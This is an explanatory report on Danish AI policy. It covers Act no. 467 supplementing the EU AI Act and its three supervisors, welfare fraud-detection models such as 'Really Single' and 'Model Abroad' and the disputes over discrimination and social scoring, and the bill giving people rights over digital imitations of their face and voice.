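# AI policy in Denmark: the AI Act law, algorithms that profile citizens, the deepfake bill and the Gefion supercomputer

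## Who sets and enforces the rules for AI in Denmark

Denmark is an EU member state of about six million people, with one of the most digitised public administrations in the world. Every resident has a personal CPR number, which lets public authorities link registers of income, housing, family and benefits. Citizens log in to public services with one digital identity, MitID. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2026 report on the country's digital development, *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling*, still places Denmark high on many key measures. The state therefore holds unusually complete data on its citizens and has strong reasons to use AI on them, but it also has to supervise that use.

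Most of the binding rules come from the EU. The AI Act, regulation 2024/1689, applies directly in Denmark and sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified harm or harm in an unrelated context. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants' CVs, are legal only if they meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face hardly any new duties. The European Commission enforces a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large systems behind today's chatbots.

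Each member state must choose its own supervisors and write its own rules on penalties. Some of the AI Act's limits on police use of AI do not bind Denmark, because a protocol to the EU treaties exempts it from much of the Union's cooperation on policing and criminal justice.

### Strategies and the Data Ethics Council

Danish AI policy began with a national strategy, which the government published in March 2019. The strategy set out six ethical principles: self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. It gave priority to health, energy and utilities, agriculture and transport, and set aside 60 million kroner for 2019 to 2027. The practical part went ahead, with municipalities and regions running state-funded AI trials known as signature projects. The effect of the principles is harder to assess, because they created no legal duties that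 citizens could enforce.

The government also set up the Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) in 2019. The council advises and takes part in public debate, but it cannot order anyone to stop using a system, impose a fine or decide a citizen's complaint. Its influence depends on whether ministers listen. Its chair, Johan Busse, has used the position to criticise gaps in supervision, as he did in the summer of 2026 (below).

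A strategic initiative of December 2024 added support for Danish language models and the text data needed to train them. By then the emphasis had moved towards efficiency. A joint taskforce of the state, the municipalities and the regions reported in June 2025. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Danish chapter comes from the law firm Bird & Bird, says the taskforce's main target is for AI to free at least 50 million working hours in the public sector by 2035, equal to at least 30,000 full-time jobs. This target is much easier to measure than dignity or explainability, and it gives authorities a reason to adopt AI quickly.

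### Act no. 467 and its three supervisors

The Folketing, the Danish parliament, adopted its first law to supplement the AI Act on 8 May 2025. *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), Act no. 467 of 14 May, took effect on 2 August 2025. It has only thirteen sections, with the full EU regulation reprinted as an annex. The law names the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet) and the Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen) as "national competent authorities" and gives them powers.

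The term "competent authority" covers both notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that test and certify high-risk systems. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems in use or on sale and can act against those that break the rules. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, other member states and the Commission. The Agency for Digital Government holds all three roles. The Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration are only market surveillance authorities, each within a limited field.

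Act no. 467 divides that work according to the individual bans in Article 5(1). The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the bill with its explanatory notes, sets out the division:

| Banned practice, by letter in Article 5(1) | Danish supervisor |
|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation or deception | Agency for Digital Government |
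| (b) Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Agency for Digital Government |
| (c) Social scoring | Agency for Digital Government |
| (d) Predicting crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Data Protection Agency, outside the Danish opt-out |
| (e) Building face databases by untargeted scraping of images | Agency for Digital Government |
| (f) Inferring emotions at work or in education | Agency for Digital Government |
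| (g) Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Data Protection Agency, outside the Danish opt-out |
| (h) Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | None; the ban does not bind Denmark |

The Court Administration takes over where the courts themselves use a banned system for administrative purposes.

Ministers may not instruct any of these authorities on individual cases, priorities or the guidance they write. Decisions can be appealed only to the courts, not to a higher administrative body. One objection is that the Agency for Digital Government promotes the technology it supervises, since it operates MitID and the citizen portal borger.dk and helps other authorities adopt AI. The ministry replied in the notes that supervision would sit in an office with experience of independent oversight under other EU laws. It added that the AI Act,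 unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes no stricter demands on how an authority organises itself. The arrangement may well satisfy the AI Act, but the office's independence would be harder to maintain if it had to investigate a system that its own agency had built.

### An app, a camera and a court

If a companion app's chatbot tells lonely users that it will suffer unless they buy more credit, and this drives some of them into debt, the Agency for Digital Government handles the case under letter (a). The agency's guide to harmful manipulative techniques, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, sets out six conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Among them, the user must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The agency acknowledges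 that the conditions are hard to separate in practice. An app that merely nudges customers towards a more expensive subscription would probably fall outside the ban. If the companion app also mishandles health data, the Data Protection Agency can act too, under the GDPR.

Face recognition is harder to assign to one authority because responsibility depends on what the system does with a face. The Agency for Digital Government oversees companies that scrape portraits from the internet to build a search database, and employers that use AI to read the mood of staff from their expressions. The Data Protection Agency oversees companies that sort faces by presumed religion. If the police scan a crowd live for a wanted person, the ban in letter (h) does not apply in Denmark, though other Danish law does. A single camera system with several functions could therefore have two supervisors, and neither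 might oversee its most intrusive use.

According to the agency's one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, the emotion ban covers conclusions drawn from biometric data such as voice or facial expression. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, and a system may register a smile but not interpret it. The ban has a narrow exception for medical and safety purposes.

Who oversees an AI tool in a courthouse depends on whether the court uses it for administrative or judicial work. If managers installed software to infer the emotions of office staff, the Court Administration would handle the case. If a judge used an AI tool while deciding a dispute, the court concerned would rule on that use itself, and a party could appeal to a higher court within four weeks. This protects judges from oversight by an administrative agency, but it also makes the court using the tool the first to rule on that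 use.

### Inspections and fines

The market surveillance authorities can demand all the information they need, including technical specifications and access to software. They may enter business premises at any time without a court order, examine an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts, with police help if necessary. The ministry narrowed these powers in its notes. Inspectors should normally ask for information before they visit and give notice unless evidence might disappear. The notes do not widen access to private homes.

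The ministry defended warrantless entry by arguing that a court order takes time and would be a mere formality. The second reason is weaker than the first, because a judge would examine whether a visit was necessary and proportionate, which the inspectors now assess themselves.

The right against self-incrimination is a less visible limit on the authorities' powers, but it may matter more. It applies because breaches of the bans are criminal offences in Denmark. Once an authority has a concrete suspicion that the material it has requested would reveal an offence by the company, it can no longer compel the company to hand it over and must leave the matter to the police. The duty to provide information is therefore most useful before a serious suspicion exists.

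While they investigate, the authorities can temporarily forbid the supply or marketing of a system that may pose a risk. They can also publish their decisions and order a company to comply with Article 5. They cannot fine a company that contests the fine, because Denmark uses an option in the AI Act to leave fines to the courts. Instead, the authority reports the case to the police and recommends an amount. The minister may allow fixed-penalty notices for simple cases, but only where the offender admits guilt and agrees to pay. The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for giving the authorities misleading information is 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. The limitation period is five years, because the ministry expected some cases to be large and complex.

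Act no. 467 does not apply in the Faroe Islands or Greenland. Both belong to the Danish realm, but Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* (2025) notes that they are not part of the EU.

### How early was Denmark?

Denmark passed a statute supplementing the AI Act almost three months before the EU deadline for naming authorities. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* calls it the first member state to adopt national legislation implementing the Act. Other accounts say "one of the first", which is safer because the answer depends on whether one counts Spain's 2023 decree, which created a dedicated AI supervision agency before the EU regulation was final.

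Act no. 467 also covered little beyond the bans. These had applied since 2 February 2025, but penalties only became possible on 2 August that year. The government planned a second law for the rest, and the Agency for Digital Government sent out a draft in September 2025. *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the intended starting date. The new law would repeal Act no. 467 and cover high-risk systems and transparency duties as well as bans.

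It would also change the model of supervision. Chambers describes a sectoral system in which authorities supervise AI within their own fields, while the Agency for Digital Government coordinates and the Court Administration remains responsible for the courts. An authority that already knows medical equipment is better placed to judge an AI system inside it. But the system would divide responsibility between authorities in more areas, as already happens with face recognition, and increase the need for someone to decide which authority acts first.

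The bill was on parliament's agenda for 17 March 2026, but it lapsed with the general election. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that some of the AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 with no Danish authority in charge of them. Busse objected that the rules were "not symbolic", yet a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry argued that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority that can give them guidance. The ministry told B.T. that it expected to reintroduce the bill as early as possible in the coming parliamentary year.

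Denmark was early with the bans but late with the transparency rules. The Folketing had not given the new task to the three authorities named in 2025.

### The EU presidency and the delay of high-risk duties

The gap would have been much wider if the EU had kept to its original timetable. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products a year later. Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2025, so it was chairing meetings of the member states' ministers when the Commission proposed a postponement in November. The proposal, known as the digital omnibus on AI, was part of a broader effort to simplify EU rules for business. Protecting children online was also prominent in the presidency's digital work, and ministers signed a declaration on it in Jutland in October.

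The main argument for delay was that companies needed technical standards to know how to meet their duties, and those standards were late. In the final text, the Council of the European Union (2026) also cites implementation problems and the risk that supervisors would overlap or interpret the rules differently. Denmark's missing authorities lend some support to this argument, since a deadline is of little use to a company documenting a high-risk system if no regulator can answer its questions.

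The case against postponement concerns the people affected by these systems. The postponed duties, which cover data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness, matter most where a system helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Danish law still protects these people in the meantime. The GDPR applies, and employers may not discriminate, whatever tool they use. Chambers notes that public authorities must be able to document that an AI system took in all necessary information and weighed only fair and objective factors. But to use these protections, a rejected applicant first has to suspect that software played a part. The high-risk rules would put more of the burden on those who build and use the system, before anyone is harmed.

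The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates for the two groups of systems. Parliament voted in June 2026, and by 10 July both Parliament and the Council had formally approved an act that gives companies more time, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The delay meant that Denmark no longer needed supervisors for high-risk systems in August 2026, when it had none.

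### What the supervisors have done

Enforcement of the bans has started on a small scale. The Agency for Digital Government announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections under the AI Act (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was one of the industries it visited. Call centres are a plausible place to look for breaches of the ban on emotion recognition, since software can analyse employees' voices throughout the working day.

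The budget is harder to judge because the ministry gave no figure when it presented the 2025 bill. It acknowledged that supervision would require extra spending on salaries, training and IT, but attributed the cost to the EU regulation. After the election, digital affairs moved into a combined Ministry of Research, Education and Digitalisation, while the agency kept its name.

The authorities' work has been more visible in the regulatory sandbox, where they advise selected projects on the law while an AI system is being developed. The Agency for Digital Government and the Data Protection Agency opened the first round before the AI Act required a sandbox. The reports published from that round dealt only with the GDPR and are not binding. A second round, from June 2025, admitted two projects. The charity Børns Vilkår is building simulated conversations so that professionals can practise difficult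 talks with children, and the company BrainCapture is developing a system that classifies EEG recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Applications for another round opened at the end of March 2026. Two projects is few for a country with large ambitions for public-sector AI, though both raise questions that other developers will face.

Much of the everyday supervision of AI still happens under data protection law. On 1 December 2026 the Data Protection Agency announced in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that it was paying closer attention to personal data that companies and authorities unintentionally process in publicly available AI tools, after many reports of data breaches. The agency supervises this under the GDPR, so it needs no new designation under the AI Act, and its supervision covers ordinary office use that the Article 5 bans do not.

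The government has meanwhile worked on a separate law on how public bodies may develop and use AI systems that process personal data. Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations* calls it the AI Authorisation Act. A version appeared in February 2026, and a revised draft, the Agency for Digital Government's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), went out for consultation on 14 September. Danish authorities had been using algorithms on personal data for years before the ministry drafted the law, including to choose which benefit recipients to investigate for fraud.

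## Algorithms that select citizens for investigation

Risk profiling by the state uses personal data to estimate how likely a person is to have broken a rule or to need help, so that officials know whom to look at first. It differs from automated decision-making, in which a computer grants, refuses or stops a benefit. When a welfare authority profiles recipients, a caseworker still makes the decision, but the model influences which cases the caseworker opens.

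Under the GDPR, a decision that seriously affects someone can be fully automated only on limited grounds, such as a law that permits it. In the 2023 *Schufa* case, about a German credit score, the EU Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive part in the outcome. In *AI i den offentlige sektor*, the legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen consider the ruling relevant to public authorities too, and point out that it is still unsettled when an automated step becomes decisive. Profiling models must also comply with administrative law and the ban on discrimination. The Danish Institute for Human Rights discusses both, along with data protection, in its report on such models.

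Error rates matter because fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of 100,000 recipients cheat. A model flags 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the honest recipients:

| Invented example | Cheating | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About 85 per cent of the people this model flags are innocent, although it is wrong about few of the people it assesses. Error rates can also differ between groups, which the total does not show. If the model flagged 10 per cent of honest recipients in a minority and 5 per cent of other honest recipients, honest members of the minority would run twice the risk of an investigation. Someone would have to count the errors for each group separately to discover that. Küçüksu and Olsen mention a real AI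 system with too high an error rate, which Horsens municipality used in benefit fraud cases.

### Gladsaxe and POL-INTEL

Gladsaxe, a municipality outside Copenhagen, wanted to use a model to find vulnerable children before anyone had reported a concern. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), the model combined data on unemployment, health care and social conditions and analysed more than 200 risk indicators. Jacob Mchangama and Hin-Yan Liu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that it assigned 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment, and that divorce also counted. A high score was meant to alert social services to the family.

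The municipality needed an exemption from the ordinary rules to combine such data on families whom nobody suspected of anything. It dropped the model in 2019 after a public backlash over privacy. Helping children early is a sympathetic aim, but this kind of profiling gives parents a reason to avoid treatment for depression if they know it adds points to their score.

Danish police have used POL-INTEL, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, since 2017. It lets officers search police case files, population and vehicle registers, number-plate readings and other sources at once, and it can show the results as maps or as networks of people, vehicles and addresses. A 2017 amendment to the Police Act provides the legal basis by allowing the justice minister to set rules for "cross-cutting information analyses". Police use the platform in investigations and to plan where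 to send officers, but outsiders have little information on how its analyses affect who gets stopped.

Whether POL-INTEL is predictive policing depends on the definition. Its defenders say that it retrieves and displays information the police already hold, and does not calculate how likely a person is to offend. Critics reply that a map of past burglaries becomes a forecast once commanders use it to decide where to patrol, and that recorded crime partly reflects where the police looked before. The case for calling it prediction is stronger for places than for people. The AI Act's ban on crime prediction concerns individuals, and the Danish opt-out limits how far it applies to the police, so most restrictions have to come from Danish law.

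### From the registers to the caseworker

Benefit control affects far more people. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) is the public authority that has gradually taken over most benefit payments from the municipalities since 2012. In 2021 it paid about 241 billion kroner to some 2.4 million people. The pension institution ATP administers the benefits for UDK and builds its fraud-control models, some of which the IT company NNIT has developed.

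UDK and the municipalities check benefits in three steps. Caseworkers first assess whether an applicant is entitled to the benefit and later carry out the follow-up checks that the law requires. The models are used in the third step, in-depth control, so they select from people who already receive benefits.

The Joint Data Unit, which UDK and ATP set up, starts by merging registers. The population register supplies addresses, moves, citizenship, place of birth and family ties, and the buildings register supplies home size and number of rooms. The unit also uses data on income, tax, health, student grants and cars, while a sister unit collects information from authorities abroad. The models then run on a cloud system called SPARK and produce an *undringsliste*, a list of cases that give cause to wonder. Control teams at UDK or in the municipalities take cases from this list, as well as from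 neighbours' tips and police reports, and a caseworker investigates them.

UDK told Amnesty International that it makes no automated decisions to citizens' detriment, which would be illegal, and that nothing happens until a caseworker has reviewed the case. This is a good answer to the charge that a computer takes away people's benefits, but it does not address the complaint that the wrong people are investigated. Municipalities also receive the models' predictions without details of how the models work, so a caseworker may not be able to tell why a case was flagged.

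Citizens may not know that an algorithm selected them for investigation. According to the official borger.dk guide *Why and how Udbetaling Danmark processes your personal data*, UDK tells applicants what types of data it processes and what rights they have. But Amnesty found no duty in the Public Administration Act to tell people that an algorithm led to the case against them. People who don't know this can dispute the facts of their case, but would find it hard to challenge their selection.

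As early as 2019, the legal think tank Justitia criticised the growth of the system in its analysis *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning*. Justitia accepted that a welfare state needs to check payments, especially for deliberate cheating, but objected that since 2012 legislators had kept widening UDK's access to data without citizens' consent.

### "Really Single" and "Model Abroad"

UDK had about 60 models in 2019, some of them for purposes other than fraud. Amnesty obtained redacted documents on four. One, for maternity pay, was trained on only about 30 known fraud cases to recognise fictitious employment. Another looks for unusual patterns of sick leave.

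"Really Single" concerns the extra child allowance and pension supplement that Denmark pays to single people. Couples can wrongly collect these benefits by hiding that they live together. The model uses an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual cases, which repeatedly splits the data at random points, such as a certain income or number of square metres. An unusual household takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than one that resembles many others. The model therefore measures how much someone differs from the pattern among recipients, without needing examples of proven fraud.

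Its known inputs include income, marital status, earlier partners, length of stay in an area and in the country, and a "housing score" that uses the size of the home and its number of rooms. UDK also supplied a chart of SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs:

score = average score + contribution of housing + contribution of income + …

A SHAP value measures how much an input moves the score by comparing the output with and without that input, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. The housing score and an input labelled "rel atypical resident score" had particular influence. UDK redacted how it constructs them. SHAP values cannot establish that an unusual home is good evidence of fraud.

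UDK officials gave Amnesty the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. Few people would object to a check there, but treating a three-generation household as suspicious is harder to defend. Amnesty cites a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, which found that 3 per cent of older people in the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14 per cent of older Arabs, 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. A model that gives weight to household size could therefore select by ethnicity even without ethnicity as an input. How much "Really Single" does this also depends on its other inputs.

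Cohabitation, which the model is meant to detect, is also a vague concept. Under UDK's guidelines, it depends on whether two people who could marry share the financial and practical advantages of a common household. There are no fixed boundaries, and people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. The registers don't show how two friends divide the rent, though a caseworker can ask them.

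In 2023, 54 per cent of the "Really Single" cases that the control unit opened turned out to be legitimate, so more than half of the investigations were needless. That is still a much better hit rate than in the invented example. The figure covers only opened cases, not everyone the model flagged, and it does not separate fraud from honest mistakes. Amnesty asks too much when it concludes that UDK must ensure false positives do not occur, because, as Amnesty itself explains, reducing one type of error risks increasing the other. Random checks would also reach innocent people.

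"Model Abroad" identifies recipients who may have left Denmark without telling UDK. It scores the strength of a person's ties to other countries, using entry and exit, citizenship, an unknown spouse, income, property and bank accounts. UDK then gives priority to groups with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The model rates the strength of a person's ties relative to those of other recipients, and there is no outside standard for how strong a tie must be to suggest an undeclared move.

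According to the documents, the score refines the search but does not directly identify possible fraud. This makes little difference to the person concerned, because the refined search still determines who is investigated first. Ties abroad are clearly relevant when a benefit requires residence in Denmark. The focus on non-EEA countries is harder to justify, because people can also move to Sweden or Spain without reporting it. UDK could perhaps argue that EU rules let recipients keep some benefits when they move within the EEA and that European authorities exchange information more easily, but it would still have to show that this justifies using citizenship.

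### A risk of discrimination, but no measured rates

Amnesty worked on *Coded Injustice* from May 2022 to April 2024 and published it in November 2024. Its researchers conducted 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and people affected, including six women with a refugee background. They also held two focus groups with a total of 12 people with disabilities. Partner organisations helped find the participants, and GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's own account of the project, says that many people were afraid to take part. The interviews are good evidence of what an investigation feels like, but weak evidence of how common each experience is.

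The researchers could not test the models for bias. UDK refused a joint audit and would not share its code or data, saying the data was sensitive and fraudsters could exploit the details. It also said it held no demographic data for the people the models had classified and continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty acknowledges that deleting such records protects privacy, but UDK could in principle use the citizenship and place of birth listed in the population register to count results by group before overwriting the records, and keep only the totals.

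*Coded Injustice* shows a risk of discrimination but does not measure how often the models wrongly select migrants, people with disabilities or anyone else. The evidence is strongest for "Model Abroad", which uses citizenship as an input, and weaker for "Really Single", where the argument depends on how household patterns differ between groups. UDK rejected the finding that discriminatory structures are built into the models, but gave Amnesty no further explanation.

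Journalists had faced similar limits. Gabriel Geiger's 2023 investigation for WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, *How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare*, described how political alarm about benefit fraud had helped to justify ever wider use of data, and drew attention to the scoring of foreign ties. Lighthouse Reports passed documents on the models to Amnesty. It got further in Rotterdam, where it obtained the city's fraud model, could run it, and found discrimination by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. The Dutch result is a reason to test UDK's models, but it does not show whether they discriminate too.

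### Is this social scoring?

Amnesty argues that UDK's models may fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring. The argument has four premises:

1. The models evaluate or classify people using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, such as family life and ties abroad.
2. The output amounts to a social score, because it concerns how far the authority can trust someone not to commit fraud.
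3. The data comes from contexts unrelated to the purpose for which UDK uses it.
4. The score leads to unfavourable treatment, namely a fraud investigation.

Amnesty wants the system paused until UDK and ATP can show that the ban does not apply. UDK replied that its controls have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate, aim to ensure correct payments and comply with Danish and EU law. Amnesty objected that neither UDK nor ATP had supplied detailed evidence or an independent assessment.

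The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which do not bind the courts, support each side in part. They say that singling someone out for an extra inspection can be unfavourable treatment, which supports the fourth premise. One of their examples of a prohibited practice is a welfare agency estimating fraud from facts with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. But they allow an agency to use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit, because checking payments is a legitimate aim.

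Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, and the answer may differ between models. Marital status and housing are clearly connected with a supplement for single people. Citizenship has a weaker connection with whether someone has moved away, so "Model Abroad" is more likely to fall under the ban than "Really Single". Another of the Commission's examples resembles Gladsaxe, although Gladsaxe never went as far. In that example, an authority profiles families by parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in other contexts, then takes children away even over minor matters such as missed doctor's appointments.

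Amnesty's report describes a harder case, a couple married for 46 years who lived apart because the wife's disability required a nursing home. The municipality wrote to the husband that he should change his status to separated, and he had to sign a letter confirming that they did not intend to divorce. Amnesty does not say that a model selected him, but the register data used by a model would show the same discrepancy, a married couple with two addresses.

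If a model flagged this couple, it would be using relevant data, and a single letter asking for clarification would probably not be disproportionate, though repeated demands for proof might be. The couple's complaint fits the ban on discrimination better than the ban on social scoring. Disability makes couples more likely to have to live apart, so treating separate addresses as suspicious puts disabled people at a disadvantage that the authority must justify. The authority could remove much of the problem by checking whether one address is a nursing home before it writes to anyone.

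If the models are not social scoring, Amnesty regards them as high-risk systems because they help assess entitlement to benefits. It said the duties for high-risk systems would apply to UDK's existing models from August 2030.

### The legal basis for AI in public administration

Much of the Danish debate since *Coded Injustice* has been about the more general question of when an authority may use AI on personal data at all. The Data Protection Agency had taken a strict view before the report appeared. In 2022 it considered Asta, a tool from the company Schultz that estimated how long newly unemployed people would need contact with a job centre. Employment law allowed a similar tool from the state's labour market agency, but the Data Protection Agency found that this permission did not extend to Asta, and Schultz withdrew the tool.

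In 2023 the agency reached a similar conclusion about a Copenhagen system for finding citizens who might benefit from rehabilitation. The Social Services Act required the municipality to offer such help, but its wording was not clear enough to permit processing health data in this way. The agency reasoned that AI can draw conclusions far beyond those a caseworker could draw, and that the citizens concerned were vulnerable.

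Küçüksu and Olsen object that the agency generalised about AI without examining what made this system intrusive. The GDPR is meant to be neutral between technologies, and the agency did not find that Copenhagen wanted to use irrelevant data. They also describe how uncertainty hinders projects. Only six of 22 completed signature projects went into operation. Data problems were the most frequent obstacle, followed by legal questions. But the agency's caution is reasonable and applies directly to UDK, because permission to process information about a person does not settle how much an authority may infer from it.

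Oddly, Copenhagen lacked a sufficient legal basis for using AI to offer people training, while UDK has an explicit power to merge registers to control them. The agency's own reasoning raises the question of whether that power is also clear enough to cover machine learning.

Legislators have so far mostly addressed gaps in the law one at a time. A bill in the 2024–25 parliamentary year proposed a legal basis for using AI in decisions on disability supplements for students, and an executive order of June 2025 covers the Working Environment Authority. According to the municipal association KL, a new provision on employment services lets municipalities use AI for summaries, recommendations and profiling, but not to make decisions. The provision preserves the distinction between selecting people and deciding their cases, which UDK also relies on.

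Küçüksu and Olsen would prefer one framework law, with room for ministers to add detailed rules. They compare the Norwegian and Finnish approaches. A Norwegian bill of April 2025 would let authorities automate casework if they meet the usual requirements. Fully automated decisions restricted by the GDPR would still need a special legal basis. Finland permits full automation only with rule-based systems and only in simple cases that require no discretion, though machine learning may support a human decision. Neither approach alone would stop an authority from using a model to choose whom to investigate.

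The draft AI Authorisation Act is Denmark's own attempt at a general legal basis, but the government abandoned the first version when the election was called. Amnesty has asked for a binding ban on using citizenship and foreign ties in risk scoring. Such a ban might conflict with the AI Act, which Küçüksu and Olsen argue prevents member states from adding restrictions on AI beyond those the regulation allows. But they think Denmark can specify the conditions under which its own authorities move from manual casework to AI, which might leave room for a narrower rule.

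Danes support a limited role for AI. In a representative survey reported by Sandberg, de Vreese and van Dalen (2026) in *Opbakning til AI i det offentlige afspejler forskelle i danskernes erfaringer*, 86 per cent would use a simple chatbot to apply for a building permit, but only 58 per cent would use one to identify symptoms of a skin disease. Support was lower for more advanced tools, and respondents particularly opposed letting AI make ethical or final decisions. People on lower incomes were less willing to use the tools. None of the four scenarios involved fraud control, where citizens do not choose to use the system and may never learn that it was used.

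## The bill giving people rights over their face and voice

Denmark does not yet have a law giving people rights over digital copies of their face and voice. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 that would ban people from sharing realistic copies of others without consent. She hopes it can take effect at the start of 2027, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). By early December there were no reports of a final vote.

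The three governing parties and six others reached a political agreement on the bill on 26 June 2025, and the Ministry of Culture sent out a draft for consultation on 7 July. That draft, which the performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS (2025) published in English, gave 31 March 2026 as the starting date. Denmark then notified the European Commission of a revised version, as EU rules require for drafts that may affect online services, and moved the date to 1 July 2026. Many websites wrongly state that Denmark passed the law in 2025 or that it has applied since March 2026.

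IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) gives the notification number as 2025/0654/DK and reports that the Commission commented on 3 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* adds that the Commission did so under Article 5(2) of the notification directive. Such comments do not block a law, but the member state must take them into account as far as possible. The proposal had not become law by the 2026 general election, so Stampe had to start again.

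*Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version the ministry notified to the Commission, explains the provisions and the ministry's reasons at length. The October bill keeps the requirement of consent, the added protection for artists and the exception for satire. The exception still does not cover misinformation that puts others in serious danger, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Finer details may have changed between the two texts.

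### A personality right inside the Copyright Act

Under section 73a of the notified draft, nobody may make a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The characteristics include appearance, voice and movements. An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with the real person, and one distinctive feature, such as a well-known voice, can be enough. "Digitally generated" covers simple editing tools as well as AI.

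The ministry writes that the new right in section 73a is neither copyright nor one of the related rights already in the act, so it wants to add "etc." to the act's title. Copyright protects an original work and lets its author control both copying and publication. Section 73a doesn't require a person to have created anything, and it covers only publication. Headlines often call the right copyright over one's own face, which is misleading for these reasons.

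The proposed right most closely resembles a personality right, which protects a person's identity. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the proposal as new personality rights that make use of copyright law. Denmark already has some unwritten rights of this kind. In a 1965 case about the actor Buster Larsen, for example, the Supreme Court held that commercial use of a person's picture requires consent. That principle also covers genuine photographs, which section 73a does not, but section 73a would apply to non-commercial use as well.

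Data protection law covers more kinds of information about identifiable people than section 73a does, but its protection is weaker because consent is only one of the grounds for using that information. A publisher can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest instead, whereas section 73a requires consent unless an exception applies.

The Criminal Code already makes it an offence to share material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, punishable by up to six months in prison. Section 73a does not require impropriety or intent, so it also applies to people who share an imitation by mistake, but it carries no criminal penalty.

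### Everyone's right and the performers' right

A second provision, section 65a, gives performers and other artists a separate right against imitations of their performances. If someone clones a singer's voice for a new song, section 65a applies. If someone fakes a television interview in which the same singer talks about family life, the singer has to rely on section 73a. The two rights differ in several practical ways:

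| | Section 73a | Section 65a |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, including foreign nationals | Performers and artists who are citizens or residents of an EEA country |
| What it covers | Imitations of personal characteristics | Imitations of performances |
| How long it lasts | Until 50 years after the year of death | Until 50 years after the year of death |
| Satire | A new exception, with a limit for harmful misinformation | The Copyright Act's existing exception for parody, caricature and pastiche |
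| Collective licensing | No | Yes |
| Payment | General rules on damages | Reasonable payment for the use, plus damages |

The draft would also give more people the ordinary rights of a performer. These rights have so far covered only performances of literary or artistic works, which normally excluded acrobats and magicians. The ministry wants to include them. It also wants to include people who perform songs written by AI, because it is unclear whether such songs count as works. Sporting performances would still not be covered.

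Consent under section 73a must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person who publishes the imitation must prove that it was given. This matters because it is hard to prove that one never agreed to something. People can withdraw their consent at any time, but only for future publication. If a model has signed a contract for a digital double to appear in advertisements, withdrawing consent does not by itself end the contract, and general contract law determines what the model owes the company.

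Making an imitation is still allowed, and so is showing it at a private party, because the ministry sees publication as the source of the harm. Sexual deepfakes are an exception because the Criminal Code already covers the unjustified production of sexual material that improperly manipulates a real person's appearance, even if nobody shares it.

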